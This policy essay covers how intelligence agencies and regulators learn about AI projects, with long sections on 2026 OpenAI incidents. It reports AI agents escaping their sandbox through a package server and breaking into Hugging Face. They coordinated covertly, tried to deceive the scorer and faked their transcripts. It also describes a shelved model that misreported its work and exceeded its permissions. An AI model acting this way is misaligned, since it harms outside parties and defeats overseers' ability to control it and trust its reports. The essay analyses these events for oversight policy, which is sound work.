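| What the agency obtains | Chance of obtaining it if leaders approved the project | Chance if they did not | Analyst's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order | 20% | 1% | 69% |
| The remark in favour | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| The dismissive remark | 5% | 15% | 4% |

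All the percentages are invented, and each estimate starts from 10 percent. The order is stronger evidence because leaders rarely set budgets and deadlines for projects they have not approved, while people often say things they do not act on.

A remark by Xi would deserve more weight than the same remark by a minister, because Xi can turn his opinion into policy more easily. It would also deserve more weight if it described an action, such as having told a named official to start work in March, because the agency could then look for the official's instructions. But a leader's private claims about what Chinese AI can do may be sincere but wrong, since Chinese officials have told American scholars that they hesitate to report bad news to their superiors. Analysts should also allow for their own tendency to trust a report more because it is secret.

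In November 2026, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Xi and President Trump had agreed at a meeting in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks.

Bessent's account is reasonable evidence of what Xi was willing to tell an American president, but weaker evidence of what the PLA will do, because Xi was speaking to a foreign rival and Bessent had an interest in presenting the meeting as a success. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

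An order telling PLA commanders which decisions they must make themselves would be much stronger evidence that Xi meant what he said. If such an order exists, it is secret, and an intelligence agency could try to steal it. The agency could then compare it with the PLA's later procurement requests to see whether units had stopped asking for systems the order ruled out.

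## Unreleased models inside American laboratories

An American intelligence agency may recruit an official or intercept his messages to learn about a Chinese AI project, but it may not use these methods on OpenAI or Anthropic to learn what their next models can do. Outsiders mostly see only what the companies publish or must report by law. Two episodes at OpenAI in 2026 gave the public an unusually close look at private evidence about unreleased models. In July the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems, and in September OpenAI shelved a model that had behaved badly in internal tests.

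### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software weaknesses, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, running commands themselves, in environments that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet. But they could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted, and from 8 July they exploited a flaw in it to get online.

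Between 11 and 13 July the agents used leaked login details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production server processes. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of its findings. Three days later it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. It had informed law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

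OpenAI had not noticed the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted staff to strange activity inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that the address of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI told the public the next day.

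OpenAI later published a chronology of what its staff had seen, and the warnings began in May.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules | Nothing |
| 27 June | Responders had traced a security alert to ExploitGym and let the test continue | Nothing |
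| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package server | Nothing |
| 16 July | Nothing that linked its agents to Hugging Face | An unidentified AI agent had attacked Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Its agents were probably responsible | No change |
| 21 July | Its agents were responsible | OpenAI's models were responsible |

No outsider has confirmed the entries for May and June, but they are believable because they embarrass the company. They also show that information was scattered inside OpenAI. After the compromise of 5 July, the people leading the incident response did not realize that agents had been using the server to cooperate. Staff fixed the known flaws, tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents found a new way out the next day.

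### What METR found in the records

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

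In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the "flags", the pieces of data that prove a successful hack. But they wrongly assumed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it, and some of these attempts led them to Hugging Face.

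Hugging Face could not have established this motive from its own logs, which recorded more than 17,000 actions but not the reasoning behind them. Even OpenAI's records were not entirely reliable. Agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such fakes. All the fakes they saw were small, but future investigators may have to work from records that a model has altered more thoroughly.

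OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the incidents in May. Its own response was also out of scope, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators said it had removed nothing important without an explicit note. They took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. They acknowledged that some of their judgements reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. Their report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did that week, but it does not show whether OpenAI should have stopped them in June. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued for longer independent investigations that would trace such behaviour back to the training that caused it.

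### What outsiders could have known before July

Nobody at OpenAI had planned the attack, so before 8 July there was no plan for a spy to steal. The warning signs were secrets in Nye's sense, because a spy could have stolen them from the company's files. Someone who had read the alert of 27 June could have warned that agents were escaping their test environment. But OpenAI's responders had read it and decided the test could continue, so a stolen copy would have helped only if its reader had taken it more seriously than they did.

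Some traces were public. In May, agents had used leaked credentials to set up a page on Hugging Face that relayed web traffic, although OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. During the attack, they used a public Hugging Face dataset to send orders to the machines they controlled. A security analyst who found that dataset might have recognised a break-in, but would have had trouble connecting it with OpenAI. An analyst might also have forecast an accident of this general kind, though not the company or the month, because developers were testing the hacking skills of increasingly capable models with safeguards removed.

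### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved it. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done or continued a task without asking the user for permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

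The model had also become better at persisting with difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent persistent while keeping it within its permissions. The research model behind most of the July attack had also been unusually persistent.

The public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the *Journal* did not name them. OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault that led it to scrap a launch the day before its annual developer conference. But it did benefit from looking cautious, since its chief executive had endorsed calls for slower development that month. Without the scores, outsiders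 cannot tell how large the problem was or whether competitors' models would have failed the same tests.

Outsiders had one useful clue, which was that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, and found it more likely than OpenAI's previous models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. An analyst could reasonably have suspected that the next version would also exceed its instructions, but could not have been confident without test results for that version, because OpenAI was trying to correct such behaviour.

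A spy with access to those results could have known the answer before the *Journal* did, but the advance notice would have had little practical value because OpenAI didn't release the model anyway. Officials would most need internal test results when a company decides to release a model despite them, and that company would have a reason to downplay them.

A separate incident that month gives some sign that OpenAI had improved its monitoring. On 20 September a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September.

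### What Executive Order 12333 allows

Executive Order 12333 is the main presidential order governing American intelligence. President Reagan signed it in December 1981, and President George W. Bush amended it substantially in 2008. It applies alongside the Constitution and laws such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires a court order for most wiretapping inside the country for intelligence purposes. A president can change the order without Congress but cannot override those laws.

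The order protects "United States persons", which include citizens, permanent residents, and companies that are incorporated in the United States and not directed and controlled by a foreign government. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have the same protected status as an American citizen. Several provisions limit what an agency could do to learn about their unreleased models.

1. An agency may collect information on a US person only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The order lists the permitted types, which include public information, information the person consents to give, and foreign intelligence.
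2. Foreign intelligence means information about foreign governments, organisations or people, and about international terrorists. The test scores of an American company's model do not normally qualify.
3. When agencies other than the FBI collect foreign intelligence inside the United States, they may not do it to learn about "the domestic activities of United States persons".
4. If a technique would require a warrant in a criminal case, the attorney general must find probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one.
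5. An intelligence officer may not normally join an American organisation without telling its officials whom he works for. Exceptions require approved procedures and an essential, lawful purpose.
6. An agency may not ask someone else to do what the order forbids, so it could not ask an ally to spy on OpenAI on its behalf.

The order leaves considerable room for counterintelligence, the work of stopping foreign spies. If the FBI suspects that an engineer at a laboratory works for a foreign service, it can investigate him and may learn a good deal about the laboratory in the process. American agencies can also intercept a foreign service's messages abroad. If those messages contained test results stolen from an American laboratory, the agency would have obtained them by spying on a foreigner, but it would have to follow the rules on information about US persons before keeping or sharing them.

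The first provision also makes consent the most important route, because the order does not stop a company from showing an intelligence agency anything it likes.

### Voluntary sharing with Washington

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body, announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Later that month Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) relayed a report that a planned order would authorize intelligence and other agencies to review advanced models before release.

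President Trump signed an order on 3 June that called for a voluntary review framework. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August that open-weight models were exempt for the time being. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials told Semafor they had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot read the framework to learn how large a part the intelligence agencies play in the reviews.

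Voluntary sharing would probably not have prevented the July attack. The framework covers models that companies intend to release, and the research model that did most of the damage was for internal use only.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra rules for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main duties. Developers must publish a report on a model before releasing it. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24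 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the act.

The law did not cover the July attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. According to LawAI, three of the four kinds of reportable incident plainly did not apply. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI doubted that the attack met all those conditions.

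In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

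A lower threshold that still covered only completed attacks would not have helped in July, because OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection. A duty to report near misses might have helped. If the 15-day reporting period had started around 26 May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet, the state would have known by about 10 June, a month before the attack. If it had started with the alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, during the attack. Even a timely report would have helped only if someone at the state office had understood it and pressed OpenAI to act.

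New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under that deadline, a report on the server compromise of 5 July would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents got online again. Like California's law, SB 53, the act helps only if its definition of an incident covers such events. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, and want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

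Under these laws, officials learn more than the public does. Companies submit the internal-use summaries in confidence, and the California Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests. Confidentiality probably encourages franker reports, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the state to notice problems and disclose them.

SB 53 would also have produced little information about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI never released the model, so the company never had to publish a report on it. California would have received the test results only if they were part of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

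### Audits, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

An audit can test a company's claims against its records, which a self-written report cannot do. On 29 September 2026, several leading AI and technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that committed them to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent oversight committee. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that by early December they had promised to set up internal teams and hire auditors before the end of the year, and hoped the committee would meet by 31 January 2027. The audits' value will depend on whether auditors can choose which records to read and publish findings the company dislikes. OpenAI agreed to most of METR's requests but gave it neither freedom in full.

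An evaluator who works permanently inside a company could see more than an auditor who arrives after an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him. Someone with access to OpenAI's security alerts in June might have asked why a test that had set off an alarm was still running. But evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions, and those who depend on its goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it. A law guaranteeing access would reduce that hesitation.

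Whistleblowers don't need the company's permission. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose information about catastrophic risk, and lets those employees sue. It also requires internal channels for reporting concerns. Whistleblowing is most useful when a company hides or misstates something, because every other lawful route relies to some extent on the company's cooperation. But it can't be counted on, because it depends on an employee who sees the evidence, understands it and accepts the personal risk. For example, the responders who let the June test continue evidently saw nothing that needed reporting.

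### The intelligence chief's new role

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton is a former securities regulator and prosecutor with no background in the technology industry. The force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

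Trump's announcement gave the intelligence agencies no new power to collect information on American companies, and Executive Order 12333 still applies to the agencies. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the force is concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly. The Justice Department can compel evidence in an investigation. On 5 November it announced its own AI task force, which includes the FBI and will act as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

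There are good reasons to give the intelligence agencies a larger part in examining American models. The National Security Agency has secure places to keep a company's secrets and experts who can judge whether a model's hacking skills are new. The agencies can also compare an American model with what they know of foreign ones. The July attack adds another reason, because for five days nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that a foreign government had sent the agents into Hugging Face. If agencies had known about the earlier escapes at OpenAI, they could have considered an American accident from the start, which would matter a great deal if Washington were deciding whether to retaliate.

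The history of domestic spying is a reason for caution. In the mid-1970s a Senate investigation found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and that the FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups. The limits in Executive Order 12333 descend from rules presidents adopted after those findings. An intelligence agency would also probably classify what it learned, so the public would know no more than before.

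The agencies' interests could also distort their judgement. A model that finds unknown weaknesses in software is dangerous to release but useful to an agency that breaks into foreign networks. Such an agency might prefer to keep the weaknesses secret rather than let companies repair them. Clayton must both promote American leadership and consider the risks. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and an official who believes this may be slow to act on evidence that a model's release should be delayed.

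The two episodes offer little support for covert collection on American laboratories. In July the main failure was that OpenAI's staff did not understand or pass on warnings they already had, and in September the company acted on its own tests. A civilian body with legal access to incident reports could address the July problem without keeping the results secret, and could, with the company's knowledge, ask the National Security Agency for technical help. There is a stronger case for using the intelligence agencies to protect laboratories from foreign spies.

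### Foreign services and the laboratories

Executive Order 12333 does not restrain foreign intelligence services. Their officers may be breaking American criminal law if they steal a laboratory's secrets, but their own governments can still order the theft. A foreign service that had read OpenAI's security alerts in June would have known more about the company's escaping AI agents than the American public did, and perhaps more than the American government.

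Little is publicly known about how hard foreign intelligence services have tried to spy on these laboratories. On 13 October 2026, prosecutors and company officials announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI, on allegations that he had hidden a sophisticated recording device in an office there. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, staff often used the room for confidential meetings about products, strategy and dealings with governments. The allegation is unproven, and the article names no foreign service behind it. Clayton said the case showed "the lengths that people will go" to catch up with the United States, but a competitor or a private buyer might want the same recordings.

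Clayton also said that American AI companies faced both commercial and state-sponsored espionage. He gave no details, and he has an interest in stressing the threat because his office is responsible for countering it. Foreign governments' use of American models is better documented. Anthropic reported in September that Iran had used its models to track US Navy ships, and that an operation linked to China had used Claude to look for Uyghur recruits. These cases, along with American developers' reports of Chinese companies extracting answers from their models, show that foreign states value the finished products. They are weaker evidence that the same states have sources inside the laboratories.

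Even if a laboratory never noticed a theft, American agencies could discover it by intercepting the foreign intelligence service's reports. They could then warn the laboratory, provided that the warning did not expose their source.
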